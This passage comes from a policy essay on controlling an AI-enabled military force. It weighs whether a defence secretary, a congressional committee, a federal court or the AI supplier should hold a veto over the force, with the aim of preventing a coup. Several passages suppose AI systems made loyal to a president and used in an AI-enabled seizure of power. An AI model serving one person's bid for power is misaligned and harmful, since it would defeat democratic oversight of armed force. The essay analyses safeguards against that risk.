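| AI company | No, but the government can change supplier | Its own tests, and perhaps little about secret missions | Access, updates and technical help |

A defence secretary is the weakest of the public keyholders. A president could dismiss a secretary who refused and ask an acting secretary instead. Congress could require the key to pass for a few days to another Senate-confirmed official, but the president would object that this interfered with his control of the military. Mulligan notes that even a duty to consult the secretary might face the same objection. The secretary's key would still catch forged orders. It might also stop a president who was angry but not determined, because dismissing a secretary takes time and attracts attention.

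The president cannot dismiss the members of a legislative committee, but he can threaten the careers of those in his own party. If his party has a majority, the committee may approve whatever he asks. Requiring votes from both parties for approval would reduce this risk but cause more deadlock.

Information is a harder problem for legislators. Frye thought that the intelligence committees Congress set up in the 1970s had shown that its members could handle the most sensitive secrets and help supervise covert operations. But Garamendi (2026), a member of the House, writes in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* that Congress has the tools to oversee nuclear weapons but has failed to use them effectively, and complains that it held no hearings on the delayed and over-budget Sentinel missile. Legislators who don't examine a missile programme over several years may not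 do better with a drone force whose software changes every month. Forethought recommends that the legislature have its own technical experts and access to powerful AI, so that it does not depend on the executive branch's systems.

Withholding money would also be too slow for the committee to stop a coup. Congress barred further spending on combat in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1973, after years of war, but a coup may be over in a day. The committee could act in time only if it held a share of the code that unlocks the machines, and *Chadha* makes that legally doubtful.

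A federal court is the most independent of the three, since its judges serve for life, but it also has the least information. The government would write the application, possibly with help from the same AI system that proposed the operation, and there might be nobody to contradict it in a secret hearing. A permanent opposing lawyer with access to the machines' records would make the judge's approval a stronger check. Without a share of the code, a judge could only issue an order, which people might not obey during a coup. Judges can also yield to pressure from a popular president, as they do in another of Forethought's scenarios, where courts let him replace government staff with AI systems loyal to him.

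These weaknesses differ, so it may be best to combine the keyholders. The law could require the president's order plus the approval of either the court or the committee. The force could then defend the capital even if rebels had surrounded the court or the committee, as long as the other could still approve. The president would keep a veto, which his role as commander-in-chief probably requires. A plotting president would need to win over only one other institution, but he could not simply dismiss it. The rule would stop one person from acting alone, which is the only aim here, though it would not satisfy a host state.

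A key holder also has to know that the key works. The executive branch would buy the machines, store them and install their updates, so it would have many chances to disable the lock. The court and the committee would need inspectors who could examine machines at random and report directly to them. Otherwise they might discover only during a coup that refusing to turn their keys had no effect.

### The company that supplies the AI

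An AI company can also refuse, as Anthropic did in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its terms' bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

Forethought had recommended a year earlier that contracts should let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous deployments, which it thought would be relatively easy to arrange. It also argued that safeguards in a supplier's terms of service would be hard to remove, because a government cannot change those terms on its own. But the government can look for another supplier, and a competitor may accept looser terms. The company may also know little about how the military uses its model on secret networks. If the military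 has its own copy, withholding updates would take months to have much effect.

The Pentagon held, with good reason, that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces carry out lawful operations. Voters did not choose the company's managers and cannot remove them. A company with a working off-switch could disable the army during a legitimate war, or threaten to do so for commercial reasons. Forethought itself lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so giving one of them a key to the whole force could create the danger the key is supposed to prevent.

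That does not mean the president should decide alone. Congress is also part of the state, and it could write the same two limits into law. Until it does, "any lawful purpose" will include everything Congress has not forbidden. With the limits in law, a company that refused to supply a fully autonomous weapon would be obeying a statute instead of making military policy, and the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by hiring a competitor.
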